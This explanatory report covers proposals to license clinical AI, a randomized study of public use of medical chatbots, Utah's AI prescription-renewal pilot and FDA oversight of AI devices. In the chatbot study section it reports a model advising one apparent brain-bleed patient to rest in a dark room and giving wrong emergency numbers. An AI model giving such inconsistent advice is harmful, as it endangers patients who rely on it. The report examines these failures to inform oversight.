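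*Association Between Physician Time-Unlimited vs Time-Limited Internal Medicine Board Certification* (Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) also found no difference in patient outcomes, this time at four hospitals for military veterans. A study of four hospitals could easily miss a small benefit, so it doesn't prove that recertification has no effect on quality, although a rival certifying board cites it as proof. The commentary *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* describes an analysis of 33 studies. Of these, 16 favored recertification, 14 found no association and three found a negative one, but the studies were too weak to settle the matter.

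The board now lets doctors answer 30 open-book questions every three months instead of taking one exam every ten years. ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025) reports that patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on these questions were 8% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026) summarizes a newer study of 7,089 internists, in which higher scorers gave their patients fewer services of little medical value.

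*Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved*, a post on the blog Sensible Medicine, attacked the study of deaths. It pointed out that three of the study's authors worked for the board, that the doctors had volunteered for the new format, and that the researchers had measured patients' outcomes two years before the doctors answered the questions. The post's claim that the difference is "pure noise" seems too strong, because initial examination scores predict a similar difference in deaths. But its objection about timing is right, since answering questions in 2022 could not have saved patients in 2020. The study therefore shows at most that the questions identify better doctors, and it gives no evidence that having to answer them makes anyone a better doctor. A randomized trial, which the blog suggests, would settle whether it does.

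### Two proposals to license clinical AI

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, 2025) proposes licensing as an alternative to the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical software as a device. Device review suits a program that does one narrow task, such as flagging suspicious spots on a lung scan. A general-purpose model can do many tasks. One company may build it, another adapt it and a third add tools, which leaves it unclear who is responsible. A summary from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, matches each stage of a doctor's career with a stage for AI.

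A system would first take "AI national board examinations" covering the tasks it is meant to do, and then work under supervision at accredited health systems, much as a doctor does in residency. Its license would list the tasks it may perform, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital could allow less than the license permits, as hospitals do when they decide which operations a surgeon may perform. Every year the system would take updated tests, and a board would review its clinical results. The board could put it on probation, require changes, or suspend or revoke the license, and would publish these actions in a database. The supervising doctor and the hospital would be liable for riskier tasks, and the developer for tasks the system does largely on its own.

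In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) address a more ambitious use, AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. They argue that tools that only help existing doctors work faster cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors. Bergman explained the proposal to Penn LDI using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians.

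The AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the USMLE and on any relevant specialty examinations. It would then treat a set number of patients in the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases, before receiving a license for a defined role in that setting. For example, it might take patients' histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. The license would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout. A new federal office, paid for by developers' fees, would run the system, and its certification would bind the states.

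Both groups would keep checking results after granting a license, and Bressman has criticized looser arrangements, such as the Utah program he discusses in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). Regular renewal makes sense even for a model that its developer never changes, because the model will retain its knowledge but won't learn about new drugs.

### Objections to the proposals

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) discussed the Bressman proposal in an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They called the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and liked its flexibility, but thought a central regulator would still have to assess each model's particular dangers before use. They also thought that liability for errors remained unresolved and that it was unclear whether anyone could build licensing boards with enough expertise in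 AI.

Bressman and colleagues suggest that state medical boards could handle continuing oversight and discipline, though their doubt about the boards may be too mild. Boards that hesitate to discipline dangerous doctors, as Tennessee's did, would be poorly placed to act against a model that hundreds of hospitals depend on.

Gray and colleagues compared doctors' examination scores with the ratings their supervisors gave them at the end of residency. The supervisors had watched these doctors work, but their ratings did not predict patients' deaths, readmissions or any other outcome in the study. The estimate for deaths has a wide margin of error, so the ratings could have some value. Still, an "AI residency" that ended with supervisors' general impressions might reveal very little.

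Counting deaths during the residency would not work either. Suppose patients like those in Pennsylvania normally die at a rate of 2.7%, and a faulty AI raises that to 3.2%. A trial would need about 18,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Reviewers would learn much more from each patient by checking individual decisions for specific errors, such as a missed symptom or a wrong dose. Bergman's version at least allows for this, since clinicians review cases.

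Results from supervised practice in one place may not carry over to another. Bergman himself cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program for predicting severe infections, as a warning that a vendor's good results may not hold for a particular hospital's patients, and he therefore thinks hospitals should test any system on their own patients. *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), a Medscape article reposted by Awesome Capital, raises the related objection that a model can excel at one test and fail another.

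### Chatbots with and without the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomized study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether a model's medical knowledge turns into good advice. Each of the 1,298 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom, imagined having the symptoms in one of ten cases written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted a chatbot, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

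The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

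| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right action when given the full case | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The table shows that the models did worse in conversation. This happened because participants often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Participants also failed to use much of what the chatbot told them. It suggested 2.2 conditions on average, only a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

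The models caused some of the failures. For example, two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether an examination would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions in the style of medical licensing examinations, covering the same conditions as the ten cases. The models usually beat the human passing standard of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with a second AI that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results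 only weakly predicted real people's choices of action and did not predict how well real people named the conditions.

The experiment is a limited test of the licensing proposals. No participant consulted a doctor, so it doesn't show how much information participants would have failed to give one. They were not ill themselves, and the cases were written descriptions of mostly common conditions. Bergman's licensed AI would take a full history, while these chatbots mostly responded to whatever the user typed. But people with medical training have trouble using AI advice too. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors working with a model did only slightly better than doctors without it, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

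The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the percentages do not show how well today's chatbots perform. A newer model might ask about the missing symptoms and state the danger more clearly, which could close much of the gap. Or it might do better on the written cases without helping users any more than before. Bean and colleagues considered both outcomes possible, and a regulator could not tell from a higher examination score which had happened. The regulator would have to repeat the experiment with the model it was being asked to license.

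### Why a good score means less for a model

An examination tests a small part of a doctor's work, and using it as an entry test assumes that people who pass usually have the other skills too. Someone who can answer hundreds of questions about heart failure has usually spent years on hospital wards, where they also learned to calm frightened patients and notice inconsistencies in their accounts. If medical knowledge and skill at questioning patients had a correlation of 0.5 among doctors, a doctor two standard deviations above average in knowledge would, on average, be one standard deviation above average at questioning. An AI model can acquire the knowledge from text without questioning a single patient, so nobody can assume that the same correlation holds among models.

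Examiners also choose questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones. Questions that every medical graduate would get right don't do this, so examinations contain few of them and rarely test for mistakes that no graduate would make. But models can make such mistakes. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, where all the participants were in Britain, one chatbot recommended calling part of an American telephone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

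A model may also have seen the questions before, since developers train models on enormous amounts of text that could include old examinations and their answers. A model that has memorized the answers to 40% of the questions and can answer only half of the others will score 70% (40% plus half of 60%). It will pass if the pass mark is 60%, although it would fail an examination of only new questions. Human candidates study old questions too, but they can memorize far fewer of them. Examiners could reduce this problem by writing new questions after the developer has finished training the model and keeping them secret.

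Rare errors matter more for a model than for a doctor because every copy of the model shares them. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one case out of 1,000, which an examination of 300 questions would probably miss. A doctor with the same error rate would probably never give such advice to 87 patients, but a model advising a million patients would give it about 1,000 times. The median human score is therefore a poor safety standard, even if the examination measures the right skills. That standard also does little to distinguish between models if, as Bean and colleagues report, they already get nearly perfect marks on licensing examinations.

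A low score would still be useful, since a model that doesn't know the treatment for a heart attack should not be advising patients. Examiners can also test a model in ways doctors would not tolerate, such as asking it the same question a thousand times in different words. This would expose the kind of inconsistency that led to one person being told to go to the emergency room and another to go to bed. Testing a model with real people is also possible at modest cost. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298.

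## Utah's AI prescription renewals: permission tied to reviewed decisions

Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions under supervision that depends on how doctors judge its decisions about real patients. At first a doctor must approve every renewal, and the checks become lighter if the results are good. The system does not have to pass a medical examination. Doctronic, the company behind it, also runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. Its renewal service opened in January 2026 at $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026).

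### What the agreement permits

In October 2025, Doctronic and two state agencies signed the contract, which is published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026). It is a twelve-month "regulatory mitigation" agreement, under which regulators promise not to enforce certain rules while a company tests its product.

Utah's Division of Professional Licensing waived enforcement of three sets of rules. The first is the ban on practicing without a license, as it applies to the AI's renewals. The second is part of the telehealth law, so the AI does not have to keep a medical record for each patient. The third covers professional discipline, so the division will not act against a Doctronic clinician who relies on the AI, is named as the prescriber and never deals with the patient. All other law stayed in force, including federal law and a patient's right to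 sue. Federal rules don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

The original list had 192 drugs, from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants, diabetes drugs and blood thinners. The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

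A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label on the old prescription. The system compares the label with the records of Surescripts, a national prescription network, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent laboratory tests. It passes the case to a doctor if the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the patient's answers conflict. Otherwise it can approve the renewal. The pharmacist sees that an AI produced the renewal and can send it to a Doctronic doctor.

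Doctronic must report every month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of these a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients it learns of. Either Doctronic or the state's AI office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, so this permission is much easier to withdraw than a doctor's license.

Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits, which both of the company's chief executives co-wrote. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. But urgent care usually involves a new complaint, while a renewal depends on how a long-term condition has changed, so the study provides little evidence about the task Utah approved.

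### The three phases, and what the 250 refers to

In phase one of the signed agreement, doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement also includes a quarterly analysis of the cases the AI passed to doctors and an annual review of the whole system. It lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, but doesn't set a score that Doctronic must reach.

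Each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions separately before it can move to phase two, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must approve each move. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state changed the rule, which originally let the pilot advance after 250 prescriptions of any kind. The change explains why the signed agreement counts 250 patients in total, while Medical Economics reported in January 2026 that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class.

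This change matters most for less common, riskier drugs. The original list had five drugs in the class of blood thinners and related medicines. If patients had requested all 192 drugs equally often, only six or seven of the first 250 renewals would have been for that class. Seven renewals without a serious error would still be compatible with a serious error rate as high as about one in three. With 250 such renewals in the class, the highest compatible rate falls to about 1.2%.

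The new rule also counts prescriptions instead of patients, which makes it slightly weaker. Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle says many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the average patient renews two, 250 prescriptions cover 125 people. A system that overlooks someone's kidney disease will probably overlook it both times, so the second renewal adds little evidence about that kind of error.

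### What error-free reviews would prove

If doctors found no serious error in 250 independent cases, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 1.2%. Another 1,000 cases without a serious error would, on their own, put it below 0.3%, and all 1,250 together would put it below 0.24%. At 1,000 renewals a month, a 1.2% rate would mean 12 serious errors a month and a 0.3% rate would mean three.

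Phase two is a much stronger test than phase one. A system that makes a serious error in 0.5% of renewals has a 29% chance of completing 250 cases without one (0.995^250), but less than a 1% chance of completing 1,000. However, in phase two the AI is already sending renewals to pharmacies. Such a system would issue about five faulty renewals during those 1,000 cases, and doctors would find them only after the pharmacy had received the order.

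A clean record in both phases is evidence only about the system that doctors reviewed. Doctronic wants to add more drugs and make the AI less cautious, and either change could raise the error rate. The agreement doesn't require a modified system to return to phase one, so reviewers may have to detect any increase through the monthly sample.

### How long a fault could go unseen

Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month in phase three, 0.5% of them have a serious error, and doctors review 10%. The system then issues about five faulty renewals a month, and doctors look at 100 of the 1,000. The chance that a month's sample contains no faulty renewal is

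0.995^100 ≈ 0.61.

So there is a 39% chance of finding a faulty renewal in the first month. The chance of having found none after m months is 0.995^(100m), which falls to 5% after about six months. By then the system will have issued 6,000 renewals, about 30 of them faulty. On average, the first discovery would take about two and a half months, during which the system would issue about 13 faulty renewals. The agreement would also allow a 5% sample, with which the first discovery would take about twice as long.

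| Share of renewals reviewed | Chance of finding a faulty one in a month | Time until that chance reaches 95% | Faulty renewals issued by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 12 months | 60 |
| 10% | 39% | 6 months | 30 |
| 100% | 99% | 18 days | 3 |

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every serious error they see. If they miss half of them, a 10% sample also takes twelve months, the full length of the original agreement. Complaints from patients or pharmacists could reveal a problem sooner, but only if someone connects the harm with the renewal.

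Reviewing a sample also does little to protect individual patients. At 10%, nine out of ten faulty renewals go unreviewed, so even if the sample exposes the fault, most affected patients' prescriptions stay uncorrected unless someone goes back through the old cases. Doctors could reduce this risk with little extra work by reviewing every renewal for the most dangerous drugs. If requests were spread evenly over the original list, reviewing every blood-thinner renewal would add about 26 reviews for every 1,000 renewals.

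### The first results

Utah published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. The news reports *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (TechTarget) and *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare) describe the state's data sheet in detail. Both give percentages but not the number of requests, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The table converts the percentages into cases per 1,000 requests.

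| Decision | Cases per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first doctor agreed | 655 |
| – first doctor wanted more information | 65 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
| – doctor agreed that this was appropriate | 193 |
| – doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The concordance rate for recommended renewals was therefore 91%. When the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second doctor reviewed the case. One or the other found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the 720 recommended renewals. Neither would have approved the remaining renewals, about 22, on the information available.

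The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because second doctors reviewed only the renewals that the first doctors had questioned. They accepted about two thirds of these. This suggests that doctors often disagree about borderline cases, so a second doctor might also have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first had approved. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This is encouraging, but the evidence would be stronger if two doctors had independently judged every case.

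Most disagreements seem to have been minor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, that the disagreements reported so far carried no, minor or minor-to-moderate risk. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

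Doctronic supplied the risk ratings, and its own doctors reviewed the AI's decisions. The doctors may have been careful, but their employer benefits if the AI can work without them. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which is needed to check these figures.

The 87 overly cautious cases also give Doctronic a reason to approve more renewals, and Adam Oskowitz, its other co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to do so. If it approved all 87 but also let through 5% of the 193 cases that did need a doctor, there would be about ten inappropriate renewals per 1,000 requests. If all ten were serious, that would be twice the error rate in the sampling example. The state's AI office is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

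### Why agreement with a doctor is not a patient outcome

Concordance measures whether the AI and a doctor made the same decision, but they can both be wrong. For example, a patient who takes metformin for diabetes may not know that their kidneys have been getting worse. If the AI has no recent blood test, it may recommend renewing the prescription for another 90 days, and a doctor who reviews the case using the information the AI collected may approve it too. The case would count as agreement even though the renewal could harm the patient.

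The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) recognized this problem in a memo of May 6. It compared Surescripts, which lists the prescriptions a patient has filled, with a full medical record, which also has test results and doctors' notes. It concluded that missing information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which is what Doctronic does. But about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and requiring full records could exclude many of the people who most need easier renewals. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and document why any refuse.

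Concordance can also be high because most cases are easy. Suppose doctors would approve 95 of every 100 requests. A program that approved all 100 would agree with them 95% of the time and miss every request they would have stopped. A regulator should therefore separately measure how many dangerous cases the AI caught.

A doctor may also make the opposite mistake and reject a renewal that would have helped, and patients who run out of a drug may stop taking it. The memo cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. Even if he is right, faster renewals would not prevent all of those deaths, but an AI that makes occasional mistakes could still leave patients better off overall.

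To learn how the service affects patients, researchers would need to compare its users' side effects, hospital admissions and missed doses with those of similar patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way. People who choose an AI service may differ from those who don't, so the comparison would be difficult without assigning patients at random. In its status report, the office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

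### The demand for suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the program immediately, pending further discussion. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live, more than two months after the parties signed. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because the dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. It also objected that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to protect patients.

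The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the division and the AI office replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch. They denied that the state had a financial interest in the result. They also noted that the board's role is advisory and complained that its members had acted outside a public meeting, but they invited the members to examine the data and future proposals.

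The state's first answer was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it did not address the board's main worry about what would happen once doctors stopped approving each renewal. Specialists chosen by the state also could not fully replace the board, whose members might have raised different objections.

### Who answers for a mistake

Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, raised a different problem in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a faulty renewal injures a patient. A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody had brought them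 the question.

Doctronic's terms of service supported her concern. According to the state's May memo, the terms denied any liability for malpractice and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Patients kept the right to sue, but one who won might have recovered only $200. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, and the state now requires companies to have such insurance or cover the risk themselves.

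Professional discipline remains a weak point. The office's FAQ says that a licensed doctor is accountable for every order and that the licensing standards for such doctors are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement, in which the division agreed not to discipline a named prescriber who relies on the AI and never deals with the patient. Once the AI works alone, that doctor could still be sued but would have little reason to fear losing a license over the AI's renewals. Doctronic can lose its permission, so the incentive to be careful has mostly moved from the doctor to the company.

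Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted system without the scrutiny the original received. She is now on the state's healthcare AI advisory group.

### Patient protection or self-interest

The board's members have a financial conflict. The eight doctors and three physician assistants who signed the letter belong to professions that are paid to see patients and manage their prescriptions. The letter included no example of a patient harmed by the pilot, and its signers demanded suspension while doctors were still approving every renewal.

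It also described a standard that doctors don't always meet. According to the state's memo, in ordinary practice a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each patient. Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a doctor's approval. A board that insists on full reassessment only when AI does the work can be compared to North Carolina's dentists, who campaigned against teeth-whitening kiosks.

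But the medical board had better grounds for concern. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly identified specific dangers, including bleeding from blood thinners and the risks of flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The state then removed flecainide from the list. After consulting clinical experts, it also proposed that patients taking any of three blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The boards had exposed a gap, because the same memo had claimed that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

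Support from Public Citizen, a consumer group without the same financial interest, also counts in the board's favor. The group backed the suspension because no software holds a license or has a professional's duties. The American College of Physicians (2026), with 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards, but its support is weaker evidence because its members share the board's interest. Utah's board also took its complaint to officials who could refuse it, rather than ordering a competitor to close as the North Carolina dentists did.

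Concern for patients therefore seems to explain the board's specific objections better than self-interest does, though self-interest may have contributed to its broader claim that refills must remain with licensed practitioners. If an independent study found that patients did as well with AI renewals as with ordinary ones, a board concerned only with safety would accept AI renewals for the drugs studied, while a self-interested board would still object.

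### The pilot in late 2026

Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months. The state had removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, from the program. The agreement's first year ended in October 2026. According to the FAQ, the agreement would not renew automatically, and the AI office would decide whether to continue it. The FAQ did not include any findings from the independent evaluation.

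Utah nevertheless expanded the program to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

Utah has set stricter terms for pilots in which AI diagnoses and treats patients. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases. It must also never miss a "hard stop", a rule that blocks treatment for certain patients, such as pregnant women in the acne pilot. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would not have met the 95% requirement. The hard-stop requirement matters more because it tests the dangerous cases separately.

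Doctors must later check at least 10% of the work each month and review every reported injury. A severe injury immediately returns the system to full human review. This could shorten the delay in the sampling example if someone recognizes and reports the injury.

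## AI medical devices: approved software that changes

Utah's regulators can follow one company's decisions closely because the pilot is small, but the FDA has authorized more than 1,600 AI medical devices and judges them mainly on evidence from before they went on sale. A typical device is a program that checks CT scans for brain bleeds so that a radiologist can read the most urgent scans first. The evidence for such a program can go out of date if the company retrains the program, or if the program stays the same but hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients.

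### How the FDA clears an AI device

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in its September 2026 update, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The FDA authorized 42 of them before 2016 and 335 in 2025. About three quarters of the devices are for radiology. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

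About 97% of the AI devices authorized through 2023 took a route called 510(k), which requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The maker of a new brain-bleed program could compare it with an older one on stored scans, without trying it on new patients or showing that patients do better. Most of the rest were novel devices of low to moderate risk, which have no predicate and go through a separate review called De Novo. Only 0.4% went through premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices, which typically requires independent clinical evidence.

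A licensing board that worked like 510(k) would admit candidates who seem about as good as someone already in practice. Lunde (2026) warns in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. Suppose reviewers accept a program whose detection rate for bleeds is one percentage point lower than its predicate's, because their tests cannot measure such a small difference. After ten such steps, the newest program's rate could be ten points lower than the first's, although every comparison looked acceptable.

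Lunde linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and only three to studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The other devices may still work, and companies may have run studies that they did not register. A light review may also be reasonable when a program does a narrow, familiar task and a radiologist still reads every scan, because requiring a trial for each one would delay useful tools. But clearance after a light review is little evidence that patients benefit.

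### Recalls

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%), counting a recall of two devices as two recalls. Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 108 were still unresolved when the study ended.

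About 43% of recalls occurred within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. The risk of a first recall also fell over time, judging by the study's figures for the share of devices without a recall.

| Time since clearance | Devices with no recall by the end | Average yearly risk of a first recall |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| Second and third years | 93.5% | 1.6% |
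| Fourth and fifth years | 91.8% | 0.9% |

The decline in risk suggests that many faults were present at clearance and that ordinary use exposed them. If most faults came from later updates or gradual changes in patients, we would expect the risk to hold steady or rise. A regulator with few inspectors would therefore do well to concentrate on a device's first year.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. If 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, about 10% of those without it would be. A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found that missing information on clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with recalls. It adds less evidence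 than a second study normally would, because both used FDA records of largely the same devices.

The link may not be causal. Lee and colleagues relied on the FDA's public summaries, so a device they counted as unvalidated may have had a study that its summary left out. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger. Many lead to a correction, such as a software fix, and the later study found that few devices had left the market. A company that looks hard for faults may recall more often than a careless one. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" Lee and colleagues' figures, but it offered no others.

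Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the study, suggested that the FDA either require proper human studies before clearance or give approvals that expire unless evidence shows that the device works (Johns Hopkins news release, quoted by Optometry Times, 2025). An expiring clearance would resemble recertification for doctors, except that it would depend on results with patients instead of another examination. The risk of losing clearance would also give companies a reason to collect that evidence, which the present rules mostly don't do.

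### Gaps in the reports of harm

The FDA also collects reports of injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the reports on AI devices authorized from 2010 through 2023 and found that some columns were empty and that the information in others was often inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports did not describe the data that developers had used to train and test their models, so a reader could not tell whether a device had failed on a kind of patient missing from that data.

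Better forms would solve only part of this problem. A nurse can see that a pump has broken, but if a program and a radiologist both miss a small brain bleed, the hospital may discover the bleed days later and never connect it with the software. In a survey by ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, 9% of respondents reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey also covered note-taking software and chatbots, so it gives no error rate for devices, but it suggests that such errors are not rare.

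### The Epic sepsis model

Software can also perform badly in a new hospital without changing. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Bergman cited it as a warning about his own licensing proposal. Epic supplied the model with its electronic health record software, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. The FDA had not cleared it, so its performance is evidence about developers' own testing, not about the quality of the FDA's reviews.

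In 2021, a University of Michigan study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays. It measured the area under the curve, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, far below the figure the company had reported.

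Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, so in every 1,000 stays the model missed about 47 of the roughly 70 patients who had it.

Epic disputed the study, partly over what to count as sepsis. Epic had identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment and which are a poor guide to when an infection became dangerous. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered billing codes too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A developer that chooses both the test data and the definition of a correct answer can therefore mislead its customers with a good score, even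 if it reports that score honestly.

Later work across several hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. These are the hospitals that most need a warning system. The 2021 figures describe an old version in one health system, so they don't show how well Epic's current product works. But they support Bergman's advice that hospitals test a model on their own patients, even when the developer's results are accurate.

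### Approving updates in advance

A company would normally need a new FDA submission for each significant change to a cleared device. Since December 2024, final guidance has described an alternative for AI, the predetermined change control plan, and the current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan has three parts, as Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarizes them: the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. For the brain-bleed program, it could work like this:

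1. The company lists the changes it expects to make. It wants to retrain the program every three months on newer scans and to support two more brands of scanner.
2. It sets out how it will collect scans, retrain the program and test each update. An update must find at least 92% of bleeds in scans that the company did not use for training, without more false alarms than the cleared version, on every brand of scanner.
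3. It assesses what could go wrong. For example, better results on a new scanner could come with worse results on an old one.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorizes both.
5. The company tests each update. If the update passes, the company may release it without asking the FDA again. If it fails, the old version stays in use. A version that also looked for tumors would be outside the plan and would need a new submission.

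The FDA thus approves a range of future versions that it has not seen. The protection this gives depends on the tests. With 300 bleeds in the test set, a measured detection rate of 92% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the plan compared each update only with the one before, the program could get slightly worse each time, as can happen in a chain of predicate devices. Comparing every update with the version the FDA originally reviewed prevents this.

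Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad update will pass. Suppose an update that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A company that tries 20 such updates on the same kind of test has a 64% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95^20). The plan should therefore require the company to record failed attempts and test on fresh scans. The company also runs the tests itself, and Chicago's experience with teachers who graded their own pupils is a reason to have outsiders repeat some of the tests.

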